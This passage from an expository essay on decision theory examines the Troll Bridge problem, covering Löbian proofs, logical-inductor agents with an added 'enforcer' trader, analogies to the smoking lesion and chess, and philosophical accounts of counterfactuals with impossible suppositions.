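He illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent keeps the $5 or $10 it takes, and it also receives a much larger reward for being predicted to take 5, where the prediction comes from the agent's own market. Suppose this reward is $100p, where p is the market price of "the agent takes 5". Then the agent gets 100p + 5 dollars for taking 5 and 100p + 10 for taking 10. The agent can look up p, and neither action changes it, so the agent takes 10. As the market learns this, p falls towards zero, and the agent ends up with little more than $10 a round.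 An agent that the market expected to take 5 would get about $105. Exploring cannot show the agent the value of being predictable, because the market did not predict the exploration.

The troll uses the same gap between exploring and choosing, but it turns the gap into an explosion.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post mentioned a different remedy for his five-and-ten example. If the market obeys elementary logic and gives probability one to whatever has been proved, the agent takes the 10, since its payoff is easy to prove. The commenter added that the example is only an illustration and that the real concern is problems where the agent can't prove the payoffs in time. The remedy doesn't help with Troll Bridge, where the earlier agents refused to cross because they became certain of what they had proved.

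### Does the Löbian proof still work?

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) sketches an argument that inductor-based agents stop crossing, even if they initially expect crossing to go well. The agent in that post uses an early stage of the market to choose how it will use a later one, but the argument has the same form for LIEDT. The payoffs are 10, 5 and 0, as above. Let C_n be the statement "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets 0".

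The sketch follows the proof for the exploring agent, but also assumes that if the theorem prover publishes a proof of C_n before the agent decides, and n is large enough, the market will adjust to the proof enough to make crossing look worse than the stream. The agent then crosses only when it explores, which makes C_n true. C_n is then supposed to follow by a version of Löb's theorem.

Demski credited the ideas mainly to Eisenstat and wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail. Two years later, *Troll Bridge* made the claim for LIEDT with exploration and added that the agent might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time and seeming to learn that the bridge is safe, before it finds the Löbian proof. After that, it never deliberately crosses again. Demski left the proof of the LIEDT claim out of the post because it was more complicated than the others.

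The main difficulty is the assumption about the market. The assumption holds by definition for an agent that gives probability one to every theorem. In a market, a published proof changes a price only if traders act on it with enough money. The words "large enough" are also a problem, because Löb's theorem applies only if PA proves that a published proof of C_n would make C_n true. PA must therefore prove that the market has become reliable by day n. Demski suggested that the inductor could check whether its own beliefs are close enough to consistent.

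Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, commented that he did not believe the argument, though he had not thought about it carefully. He proposed a test case in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth really wants the agent to cross, and asked what happens when the trader tries to bring this about.

If this trader can hold the price up despite a proof of C_n, the agent crosses deliberately, the bridge stays up and C_n is false. The assumption about the market then fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied.

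Demski replied that it depends on the inductor. In one version, prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, which would eliminate the rich trader at once. In the ordinary version, prices only move quickly towards what has been proved. He expected the same result there, but could see how the difference might block the proof and agreed that someone should check.

### What a proof does to the price

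In February 2018, a contributor to the Alignment Forum checked this with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying put. With these payoffs, the expected utility of crossing equals the price of "the crossing is safe" given that the agent crosses, so the agent deliberately crosses when that price is above 50 cents.

The analysis agrees with Demski about the version in which prices jump. That agent probably ends up refusing to cross.

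The ordinary inductor has a loophole in its budget rule, which scales down an order only if the order could lose too much in some case still compatible with the published theorems. Once the theorem prover has published a statement, buying shares in it can't lose money in any such case, so the rule sets no limit. A trader with a few cents can then order any number of shares it can write down.

The five-and-ten problem illustrates this. Suppose a rich trader bets heavily that wolves will maul the agent if it takes the 10, and then a proof appears that taking the 10 yields 10 and no wolves. A small trader designed to act on such a proof buys as many shares as the largest number it can name. That number grows double-exponentially with the day, so this order outweighs everyone else's, and the agent takes the 10.

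The loophole helps in this example, but it also lets a proof about an action's result determine whether the agent takes that action. Löbian arguments depend on this connection, so the ordinary inductor also appears able to end up refusing the bridge, however much money Christiano's trader has.

The loophole also weakens Garrabrant's five-and-ten example, because his rich trader is vulnerable to the same small rival. The contributor suspected that whether a given inductor settles on the 5 or the 10 could depend on the order in which proofs appear. If so, a trader's wealth does not protect its bad bet, but the agent's choice depends on the order of proofs, which is just as arbitrary. Benson-Tilsen had found much the same for agents that search for proofs in a known order.

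To close the loophole, the contributor changed the budget rule so that it also limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at one time. The limit depends on the trader's budget and its record of gains and losses. A small trader that has seen a proof can then place only a small order, so the price moves towards certainty gradually.

Strictly speaking, the modified market is no longer a logical inductor. A trader could exploit it by placing rapidly growing orders on settled statements, because prices move too slowly toward the settled values. The contributor argued that the market still keeps every property that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for theirs. Their proofs use traders whose orders never exceed what they are sure to own by more than a constant, or traders that can be rewritten to behave this way, and the new rule hardly affects such traders.

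### A trader that keeps the price above 50 cents

With the new rule in place, one can add Christiano's rich trader, which the contributor called the enforcer, to the market. The enforcer waits until the market is reasonably accurate and then buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. It buys more as the price falls, up to its entire starting wealth at 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer doesn't run out of money, the price stays above 50 cents and the agent crosses every day it isn't exploring.

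The other traders, who together form the supertrader, can push the price down only by selling to the enforcer, and they lose money by doing so. Suppose the agent explores on 2% of days and crosses on half of those. Over 10,000 days, it crosses deliberately 9,800 times and by exploring 100 times. On the remaining 100 days it stays put, and the conditional bets are void. If the enforcer buys one share a day at 51 cents, it gains 49 cents on each deliberate crossing, for a total of $4,802, and loses 51 cents on each exploratory crossing, when the bridge explodes, for a total of $51. The enforcer's net gain is $4,751, and the sellers lose the same amount.

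If, by bad luck, several of the first crossings are exploratory, the sellers could become richer than the enforcer and force the price below 50 cents. The agent would then cross only when exploring, and the enforcer would have no way to win its money back.

Gambler's ruin is a standard result in probability theory about such contests. In its simplest form, a gambler who wins only 1% of rounds, at equal stakes, has a chance of (1/99)⁵, or about one in ten billion, of ever being five rounds ahead. The market is more complicated because the sellers choose the size of their bets and many bets can be open at once. The contributor therefore needed the stronger claim that a player in a losing game against a sufficiently richer opponent will almost certainly never catch up, whatever its strategy. They were extremely confident of this but did not prove it. If the claim is true, a rich enough enforcer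 keeps the agent crossing forever, with a probability as close to one as desired.

The argument also requires fair feedback. If news of explosions arrived at once but news of safe crossings came after long delays, the enforcer would lose money immediately while its winnings stayed tied up in open bets. Observing the payoff directly after each decision rules this out.

Another simplification is harder to assess. The argument treats each day's payoff as completely uncertain until the theorem prover reports it, but a Löbian proof of C_n would give information about that payoff in advance. If the enforcer succeeds, C_n is false on ordinary days and PA, if sound, will never prove it, so the simplification may be harmless. The contributor expected it to make little difference, but the proof doesn't establish this.

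The contributor described the construction as "custom-designed and horribly hacky" and thought that the true solution would somehow do without exploration. It is a hack partly because its designer already knows that deliberate crossings are safe and pays a trader to bet on them. But if the designer were wrong and the bridge always exploded, the enforcer should lose money on every share until it had none left, and the agent would then stay away.

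### How much the starting beliefs matter

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* says that the agent in Troll Bridge refuses to cross regardless of its priors. Demski relied on the same claim to distinguish Troll Bridge from the case of a simple reinforcement learner. If the enforcer construction works, the claim is too broad, since an agent that learns mathematics over time and reasons about its own code can keep crossing because of its initial beliefs.

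This agent escapes by not fully respecting logic, since its prices can lag behind a proof it has already seen. The general claim does seem to hold for agents that become certain as soon as they see a proof. But the lag is a mild failing because, by the contributor's account, the market keeps all the good properties that made people want logical inductors. An agent can therefore respect logic in a weaker sense, by coming to believe whatever is proved, without having to refuse to cross the bridge.

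The evidence on both sides is incomplete. Demski had not checked his 2017 sketch and left the proof for LIEDT out of the 2019 post, and the enforcer depends on an unproved conjecture. The 2018 analysis found a way for the ordinary inductor to fail but did not prove that every such inductor fails this way. It is therefore plausible that some inductors will cross for years and then suddenly stop, but nobody in these exchanges established that all of them will.

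### Judging actions by promises kept

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer abandoned conditioning an inductor on actions. They write that maximising expected utility with an inductor's probabilities fails for the kind of reason Garrabrant described. Randomising over actions would help, but they do not think a theory of rationality should require it.

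Their agent chooses among hypotheses instead of pricing statements. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also gives its own estimate of what it will receive. Their criterion has two parts:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the total shortfall of rewards against promises in those tests must grow without limit.

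An auction can produce such an agent. In each round the hypotheses bid, and the highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so one that keeps overbidding runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for instance 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Every hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so none is shut out for good, but the total allowance per round shrinks to zero.

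The theory doesn't define rewards for actions the agent did not take. It still guarantees that if some easily identified option always gives at least a certain reward, the agent learns to get at least that much on average.

This guarantee applies to the simplest Troll Bridge, where the bridge explodes only if PA is inconsistent. The payoffs can be rescaled to 0 for an explosion, 0.5 for the stream and 1 for a safe crossing. One hypothesis always recommends crossing and promises 1. If PA is consistent, the agent earns 1 whenever it follows this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's shortfall is always zero. The agent can therefore give an estimate below 1 only finitely often, by the second condition. It must then earn 1 on average, by the first condition, so it crosses in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

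The guarantee requires only that crossing actually yields the higher reward, not a proof that it will. A hypothesis that relied on a Löbian proof would recommend the stream and could accurately promise at most 0.5, so it would be outbid in the long run.

A troll that punishes exploration is harder to translate to this setting, because every choice in the auction is also a test of the winning hypothesis. A troll could destroy the bridge whenever the winner paid with its allowance rather than past earnings. A hypothesis that recommended crossing might then never build the successful record it needed. This troll would resemble Demski's troll that demands a history of safe crossings, which he did not count as a real instance of the problem.

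## Is refusing to cross a mistake?

An inductor that keeps crossing is an improvement only if crossing is the right choice, and some readers of *Troll Bridge* doubted that it is. One thought the first agent's reasoning seemed sane when written this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own logic consistent, so my logic is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that it was not obviously pathological, but he did not think it was obviously sane either.

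### The smoking lesion

The argument that refusing to cross is a mistake starts from an old objection to EDT. In this version of the earlier medical example, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking does not cause cancer. Suppose a woman values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100, and that 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. A simple evidential calculation gives 1 − 80 = −79 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so it favors abstaining. But she either has the lesion or doesn't, and in both cases smoking would leave her better off by 1.

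Demski compares the two problems point by point:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A genetic lesion | An inconsistent logic |
| Effect on the choice | People with the lesion tend to smoke | An inconsistent agent crosses |
| Effect on the outcome | The lesion causes cancer | The troll destroys the bridge |
| Argument against acting | Smokers get cancer more often | A Löbian proof shows that crossing ends in an explosion |
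| Common intuition | She should smoke | The agent should not expect an explosion |

He has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he finds the usual set-up of the smoking lesion problem unsatisfactory. The proof-based agent behaves like an evidential one because both treat a choice as if it were an observation, adding the action to what they know and working out what follows.

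The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this. Some rivals of EDT give the same verdict there. Troll Bridge may be a clearer example of managing the news. The agent gives up 10 points to avoid evidence that its logic is broken, but wading through the stream doesn't repair the logic.

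The second row of the table depends on the agent's code. For the agent that checks the stream first, crossing is evidence that PA is consistent, and it does cross. This fits the analogy, because an evidential reasoner would have no reason to abstain if the lesion made people less likely to smoke.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes two standard replies that defenders of EDT give to the medical case. According to the "tickle defence", the lesion works through an urge to smoke, which the smoker can notice before she chooses. Once she has counted the urge as evidence, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so she can smoke. The "ratification defence" requires a choice she would still endorse if she knew she was going to make it. If she knew she would abstain, she would think herself probably healthy and would rather smoke, so abstaining fails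 the test.

Both replies fail when the link between the act and the fault is perfect. Suppose an infallible predictor tells her that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she has no lesion and won't. Even complete knowledge of her urges doesn't break this link. The agent in Troll Bridge is in a similar position, since it has proved that it never crosses safely. It has no useful "tickle" either, because it can't establish that PA is consistent by inspecting its own reasoning. Demski, who has defended EDT against similar objections elsewhere, says those defences do not work against Troll Bridge.

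### Does the agent think it controls arithmetic?

Another objection is that the agent acts as if its choice could make PA inconsistent. A commenter questioned this reasoning with the example of an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can falsely prove that jumping is wise. Surely the faulty reasoning causes the jump rather than the reverse, so the agent does not choose whether it is insane by choosing whether to jump.

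Demski agreed about the direction of causation. The agent decides by working out what its action implies, so it behaves as if it controlled whatever the action implies, though Demski does not claim that it has any beliefs about causes. Causal decision theorists similarly accuse EDT of treating correlation as causation, although evidential theorists would not describe themselves that way.

Another commenter wrote a speech in the agent's defence. If you reasoned in PA and saw a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling, you would have a contradiction, so PA would be inconsistent. In that sense PA's consistency depends on the ball, just as it depends on an agent that might do what its source code rules out. If you answer that no ball could do both, you are relying on PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove.

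The reply is that there are two ways to say that PA is consistent. For any statement A, PA proves that A and not-A are not both true, so an agent using PA is certain that the ball won't both stop and keep rolling. The troll's rule uses a different statement, expressed in terms of code numbers, that no proof of a contradiction exists in PA. PA can't prove that statement, so the agent is unsure whether PA is consistent, even though it is sure that the world is.

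Demski nevertheless did not directly object to the idea that an agent could control PA's consistency by doing what PA rules out. He objected that being certain of the explosion seems absurd, especially when the agent's belief is part of the reason for it, and that such thinking leads to poor results. His case therefore depends mostly on the charge of circularity.

### Rejecting a winning move

Demski illustrates the circularity with chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence. She concludes that she would probably miss the checkmate if she made the move, so she doesn't make it.

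His rule is that a player should work out what a move would lead to, without assuming she has gone mad, before she decides whether the move would be mad. Otherwise she may avoid a move for seeming mad when her avoidance is the only reason it seems that way.

The commenter who had called the agent's reasoning sane objected that inferences about one's own skill are often sensible. If a chess player's skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were poor, she should be wary of lines that require precise play. The commenter also imagined a player made of three subroutines that vote on each move. One favors moving big pieces, one plays good chess, and one tries to win given how the other two vote. The third has good reason to vote against a gambit that the first would later ruin.

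Demski conceded that if a move looks like one people make on a bad day, it makes sense to expect more bad moves after it. He added that the reasoning in Troll Bridge also makes sense if it works the same way.

Demski still rejected circular reasoning in which a move is bad because it leads to a bad outcome, the outcome is bad because the player's later moves will be bad, and her later moves will be bad because she made this one. In this case, the player has no prior reason to think that the move is one a poor player would make. Demski had no natural chess position that would produce such a loop, so he could only add the troll to the game as an opponent who reads the player's source code and defeats her strategy if she adopts it for a dumb reason.

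The loop does not describe both kinds of agent equally well. The proof-based agent has a reason to treat crossing as a bad sign that does not depend on the Löbian argument. It may act only on proof and cannot prove that the bridge is safe, so if it crosses, something has probably gone wrong. Another commenter compared it to an agent that acts only when it is certain that its logic is consistent. That agent never acts, but it is not making a mistake, because the certainty it needs does not exist. Demski said he could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent is more like the sane chess player.

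He did not extend this to the probabilistic agent, which can cross as a calculated risk. That agent has no prior reason to think that crossing would be dumb, and even a good reason for suspicion would not justify certainty. Its proof is circular only in the sense that it lacks such a prior reason, since Löb's theorem makes the proof as valid as any other in the agent's logic. The complaint is that the agent should not base its action on what it has proved.

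### What an observer would infer

The best defence of the agent is that its belief is true. Someone who knew the first agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would rightly infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The commenter who wrote the speech about the ball concluded that the agent is "reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is".

Another commenter defended this view by comparing it to how mathematicians adopt new axioms. The other usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the axiom of choice, so to suppose that it holds, one adds it to them. Similarly, if PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes that the first agent crosses. Adding "the agent crosses" to PA gives a theory that proves PA is inconsistent, so on this view one should suppose that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed.

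Another commenter replied that the inference is correct for an observer, but that the agent should not use it to decide. The observer has seen the agent cross and wants to explain why, while the agent wants to know what crossing would cause and should ignore what it would merely reveal. Demski said this was exactly the problem he meant. A doctor who sees a patient smoking may reasonably test for the lesion, but the patient has no reason to abstain to get a better result.

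This reply explains what seems wrong with the agent's reasoning but does not give the agent a rule to follow. In Newcomb's problem, an observer can infer the prediction from the choice, and under UDT the agent should use that inference too. The commenters tested the distinction on two other bridges.

The first bridge is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. A ban on inferring proofs from actions would rule out this reasoning, but the agent would lose nothing, because the bridge can be proved safe without considering what the agent does. PA proves from the bridge's description that if the bridge is provably safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the bridge is safe.

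The second bridge is safe if and only if the agent decides to cross. As in Newcomb's problem, there is no proof of safety independent of the agent's choice. One participant answered that knowing this equivalence is not enough to justify crossing. Suppose an agent knows that an ordinary bridge is unsafe and that it won't cross. Then "the bridge is safe if and only if I cross" is true, because both parts are false, but staying off is still right. The agent should cross only if the bridge's safety depends on its decision. To tell these cases apart, it needs an account of when a fact depends on a decision, which theories of logical counterfactuals try to provide.

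### Fairness and bad reasons

Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based decision theory consider the problem unfair. They argue that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think its action can control whether PA is consistent, so its reasoning is not bad. Demski agrees that whether the problem counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think this.

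A poor result does not by itself discredit a decision theory. *Achilles Heels* describes a powerful being that destroys any agent it judges to be using decision theory X. X can be any theory, so every theory does badly somewhere. The dispute over Newcomb's problem also showed that not everyone judges rationality by results. Schwarz thinks that taking both boxes is rational even when both are transparent, although almost everyone who takes one box then leaves with a million dollars and most who take both leave with $1,000. On that view, the success of a program that simply crosses the bridge would not show that the reasoning agent is irrational.

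The complaint that the troll punishes a way of reasoning applies more to the probabilistic version of the problem than to the first. In the first version, the payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent, so any two programs that cross receive the same payoff. In the probabilistic version, the troll checks whether the agent assigned probability zero to crossing, so two agents that cross can receive different payoffs. Refusing to cross is therefore easier to excuse in the first version, where the troll is fairer, than in the probabilistic one.

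The troll is supposed to destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which needs a definition. The commenter whose proposal Demski had said begged the question wanted a definition that applies to every agent. The simplest form of the proposal counts any crossing as dumb if PA proves that crossing yields −10. Let C again be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses.
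2. The troll's condition holds, so it destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
3. C is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

None of these steps refers to the agent's code. The troll destroys the bridge under everyone who crosses, including a program whose only instruction is to cross. No theory of counterfactuals could recommend anything better than the stream, so refusing to cross is correct, and the problem can't be used to distinguish good theories from bad ones.

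In the commenter's own, slightly milder version, the troll punished only agents that wrongly expected a better result or that crossed under the chicken rule. An agent could still cross safely if it expected less than −10 from staying off the bridge. The commenter thought this would be a silly belief, and that a troll might reasonably punish it too.

Demski's standard is that the troll should punish crossing only for a reason that supporters of the decision theory being tested would agree is bad. Inconsistent logic meets this standard because, in many other situations, a proof-based agent would expect a future self with inconsistent logic to make poor decisions.

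As a general definition, he suggested that a reason is bad if the agent's own way of evaluating consequences predicts bad ones. He admitted that this is ambiguous in cases such as the chicken rule. That ambiguity matters because crossing under the chicken rule is the bad reason in the probabilistic version. An agent that crosses because crossing had probability zero has not evaluated the consequences. A supporter of the theory might agree that this is a poor reason to cross, or might call it a necessary safeguard that the troll should not punish.

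The commenter later proposed a troll that destroys the bridge when the agent's expectations about crossing do not match reality, and claimed that Demski's own theory would fail against it. Demski pointed out that supposing C is provable does not show that C is true, so it does not show that an agent that expects a better outcome is mistaken. The commenter withdrew that step. This troll's rule also allows either outcome, because an agent that expects to cross safely is right if the bridge holds and wrong if it explodes. Demski said that if the argument had worked, he would have accepted that he should never cross such a bridge.

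Demski tests theories of counterfactuals on simple cases, even outlandish ones, because real situations are too complicated to show clearly what a theory recommends. He does not claim that trolls are common. In *Achilles Heels*, Stephen Casper takes a more practical view and treats the problem as an example of a weakness that an adversary could exploit in an otherwise capable system.

### Stopping or undoing a line of thought

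If acting on the Löbian proof is the agent's mistake, the agent might avoid it by never finding the proof. The same commenter imagined facing the troll as an evidential reasoner, thinking "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine if I cross", and then deliberately stopping there. A program could do something similar if it had an extra action, "stop thinking about this", and regularly considered whether to take it.

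Avoiding dangerous lines of thought might also undermine the Löbian argument. In that argument, the agent's crossing implies that it crossed for a bad reason. But an agent that avoids such thoughts might cross because it had avoided this argument, which is reasonable by its own standards. The commenter was not sure whether a more complicated proof would still apply.

Demski asked what reasoning would make the agent stop thinking. If it stops because it has seen the proof, it has stopped too late. If it stops earlier, it must already know how much reasoning is good for it. Working that out is an unsolved problem, which he calls logical updatelessness. He described the proposal as evidential reasoning "within conveniently placed limits", with no procedure for placing them.

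An ordinary EDT agent can't stop halfway, because it has to finish calculating its expected utilities before it can compare them. The proposal therefore needs an agent whose estimates improve as it thinks, such as one based on a logical inductor. The Löbian proof is short, so this agent must stop early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. If it wrongly decides that a useful line of thought is harmful, it has no way to correct the mistake.

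The commenter also proposed letting the agent find the proof, then restore its earlier beliefs, mark that line of thought as forbidden and explore a different one. If the agent did this after every piece of bad news, it would ignore all negative evidence and delude itself. The commenter suggested letting the agent use its normal decision procedure to choose its own rule for these rollbacks before it did much else.

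Demski objected that an agent restored to exactly its earlier state would have the same thoughts again. The restored state therefore has to differ, and the agent may be able to deduce what it has forgotten by noticing that its reasoning has taken a different path. To avoid this, the agent would have to decide to roll back using only information it had before the forbidden thought. But then it might as well have stopped before having that thought.

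Complete forgetting can also make matters worse. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has ever realised that this arrangement exists. An agent that never realises this is safe, but one that realises it and then forgets no longer knows which action to take, and the predictor will still punish it for choosing wrongly.

The commenter pointed out that agents may need some control over their own thinking anyway, because in some problems a predictor effectively penalises an agent for thinking in too much detail. Demski did not dispute that there are many things to try. He later observed that stopping and rollback are both attempts to give the agent expectations that differ from what it could prove. He thinks any solution needs something like this. His own theory, presented in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, lets an agent cross despite a proof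 that crossing ends badly.

### Giving up Löb's theorem

One could instead keep the agent's expectations in line with its logic but weaken that logic. Ahrenbach (2024) studies this option for logics of belief and knowledge in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. He does not discuss Troll Bridge, but his remedy would block the last step of the Troll Bridge proof.

Löb's theorem holds for an agent's beliefs, and not only for proofs in PA, if four conditions are met:

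- The agent can form sentences that refer to its own beliefs about them.
- If it believes "if P, then Q" and believes P, it believes Q.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.
- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P. Logicians call this positive introspection.

Applied to belief, Löb's theorem says that if an agent believes "if I believe P, then P is true", it believes P. This makes a logic inconsistent if the logic also says that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes that it never believes a contradiction, so it also believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because the "if" clause is false. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics, including the most common logic of belief, fail in this way once they allow self-reference.

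His solution is to drop positive introspection. In the first of his two logics, an agent believes P only if its beliefs are consistent with its knowing P. The second requires only that its knowledge be consistent with its knowing P. A stronger requirement, that the agent believe it knows everything it believes, would restore positive introspection and therefore Löb's theorem. In Troll Bridge, an agent with one of these logics might still establish that if it believed C, then C would be true. But it could not conclude C from this, so it could treat the explosion as a risk and consider how probable it is.

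Positive introspection is hard to remove from an agent that can read its own code. If a calculation led the agent to believe P, it can repeat the calculation and confirm that it believes P. An agent that reasons in PA always has positive introspection, because PA proves that whatever it proves is provably provable. To lack positive introspection, an agent would need a notion of belief other than provability in PA, and it would have to lack ordinary knowledge of its own beliefs.

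The rules for knowledge in Ahrenbach's logics also have a problem. In both logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know S. This proves S, which makes S a theorem, so the agent knows S, a contradiction. The proof does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach wants his logics to handle self-referential sentences, but this one seems to make them inconsistent, although the rules for belief might remain consistent without the rules for knowledge.

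Switching to probabilistic reasoning does not remove the need for such measures. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a different difficulty. If agents must prove that their actions meet some standard, Löb's theorem obstructs attempts to show that they will keep their properties over time. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this difficulty does not affect agents that reason probabilistically. In Troll Bridge, however, these agents still refuse to cross if they respect logic.

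Giving up Löb's theorem would also put at risk a useful kind of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares two programs that play this game after reading each other's code. CliqueBot cooperates only with a program whose code is identical to its own, so it defects against one that behaves identically but is formatted differently. FairBot searches for proofs, like the program discussed earlier, and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots therefore cooperate even if their code differs. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a formal version of the intuition that sufficiently similar rational players should cooperate. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents using his logics would cooperate or defect.

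## What a logical counterfactual could mean

The remedies considered so far weaken the agent's logic or limit what it thinks about. One could instead replace conditioning with a counterfactual. English has a special form for counterfactuals. After "Bob never danced", it is odd to add "if Bob danced, Leland danced", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds fine. An agent that knows it will take the stream needs a conditional that still makes sense when the agent knows the "if" clause is false.

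The standard theory of counterfactuals, which comes from Stalnaker and Lewis, does not separate true logical counterfactuals from false ones. It uses only possible worlds, and this program returns "cross" in none of them. The theory therefore counts it as true that if the program had returned "cross", the bridge would have held, and also true that the bridge would have exploded.

No agent can choose by such counterfactuals. Suppose a program's rule is to take the action with the highest payoff in any true counterfactual, and it considers payoffs up to a million. If it takes the stream, it gets 0, but "if it crossed, it would get a million" is vacuously true, so the rule requires it to cross. If it crosses, it gets at most 10, but "if it took the stream, it would get a million" is vacuously true, so the rule requires it to take the stream, and the program breaks the rule either way.

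A deterministic physical world raises a milder form of the problem. Schwarz imagines someone who must affirm or deny a statement of the true laws of nature and the exact initial state of the universe. If the laws are deterministic, they and the initial state settle which she does. Supposing that she does the other requires changing the laws or the initial state, and philosophers disagree about which to change. Either change still gives a possible world. Neither change helps with a program's output, because the program returns the same output under any laws and after any past. A malfunctioning computer could return a different output, but it would not be running the program correctly.

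### Three replies from philosophy

In 1997 the philosopher Daniel Nolan defended the use of impossible worlds alongside possible ones. An impossible world can be thought of as a collection of statements that could not all be true together. It need not contain everything that follows from them, so one falsehood does not bring in all the others. A counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the nearest worlds, possible or impossible, where its condition holds. Nolan's example is Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have.

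There are at least two impossible worlds in which the program returns "cross". In one, PA is consistent and the bridge holds, but the program's output doesn't follow from its code. In the other, the output follows from the code, because PA is inconsistent and the program has found a proof that crossing yields 10. Nolan suggests that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one, but this doesn't help to rank two impossible worlds. Troll Bridge raises the question of which of these two is nearer, and Nolan's account makes the counterfactual informative only once someone has answered it.

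Requiring each world to be a model of PA, a structure where all of PA's axioms hold, removes this freedom but gives the wrong answer. The ordinary numbers form one model. Others contain additional, "nonstandard" numbers, and in some of these models one of the additional numbers counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. Since PA does not refute the statement that the first Troll Bridge agent crosses, there are models in which it crosses. But PA proves that crossing yields −10, so the bridge explodes in all of them. An agent that treated models of PA as its possible worlds could therefore draw informative conclusions from supposing that it crosses, but it would still refuse to cross. To imagine a safe crossing, it has to consider a world that violates PA.

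Timothy Williamson defends the standard view. He argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and by further steps of the same kind 0 would be 1, so a student who gave 0 right answers would have given 1. He thinks some of these conditionals seem false because people follow a rule of thumb, rejecting "if A were so, C would not be so" once they accept "if A were so, C would be so". The rule is reliable when A is possible but misleading when A is impossible.

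If Williamson is right, it is true both that the bridge would hold if the agent crossed and that it would explode. The agent could adopt the rule of thumb anyway, though the rule only excludes accepting both conditionals and doesn't settle which one to accept. But Williamson's claim is about what counterfactuals mean, so a designer could agree with him and still look for another procedure to compare a program's options. The procedure would need to be useful for choosing, even if it didn't match the meaning of any English sentence.

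Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak proposed a third account in 2021. Someone who says that if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets is supposing a different convention for the word "planet", not a larger Pluto. Kocurek and Jerzak similarly treat suppositions that contradict logic as changes in the conventions that govern words, including logical words such as "not". On this account, such suppositions can be informative.

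On one such reading, "if this program had returned 'cross'" means only that "cross" would have been our word for wading, so the traveller would still get wet. A more useful reading supposes that the programming language had different conventions, under which the same text would be a program that crosses. Arithmetic is unchanged, so the bridge holds. But the new conventions would also affect everything else written in that language, perhaps including the troll's rule. They would not affect a predictor that runs an equivalent program in another language, so this reading would lose the connection between choice and prediction that UDT needs in Newcomb's problem.

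### A graph of logical dependence

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) argues that decision theory needs counterpossibles, the philosophers' term for counterfactuals with impossible suppositions. Its main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

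CDT holds fixed the probability p that the other program cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defecting. But no possible world contains two correct runs of the same program with different outputs. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should suppose that the program both players run has a different output. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Since the program has only one output, one of the two suppositions is impossible.

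A first attempt to make logical counterfactuals precise adapts the causal graphs of causal decision theory (CDT). When two players run the same program, the graph has a node for that program, with arrows to both players' actions and from those actions to the payoff. The agent sets the program's node to each possible output in turn, follows the arrows to work out the effects, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

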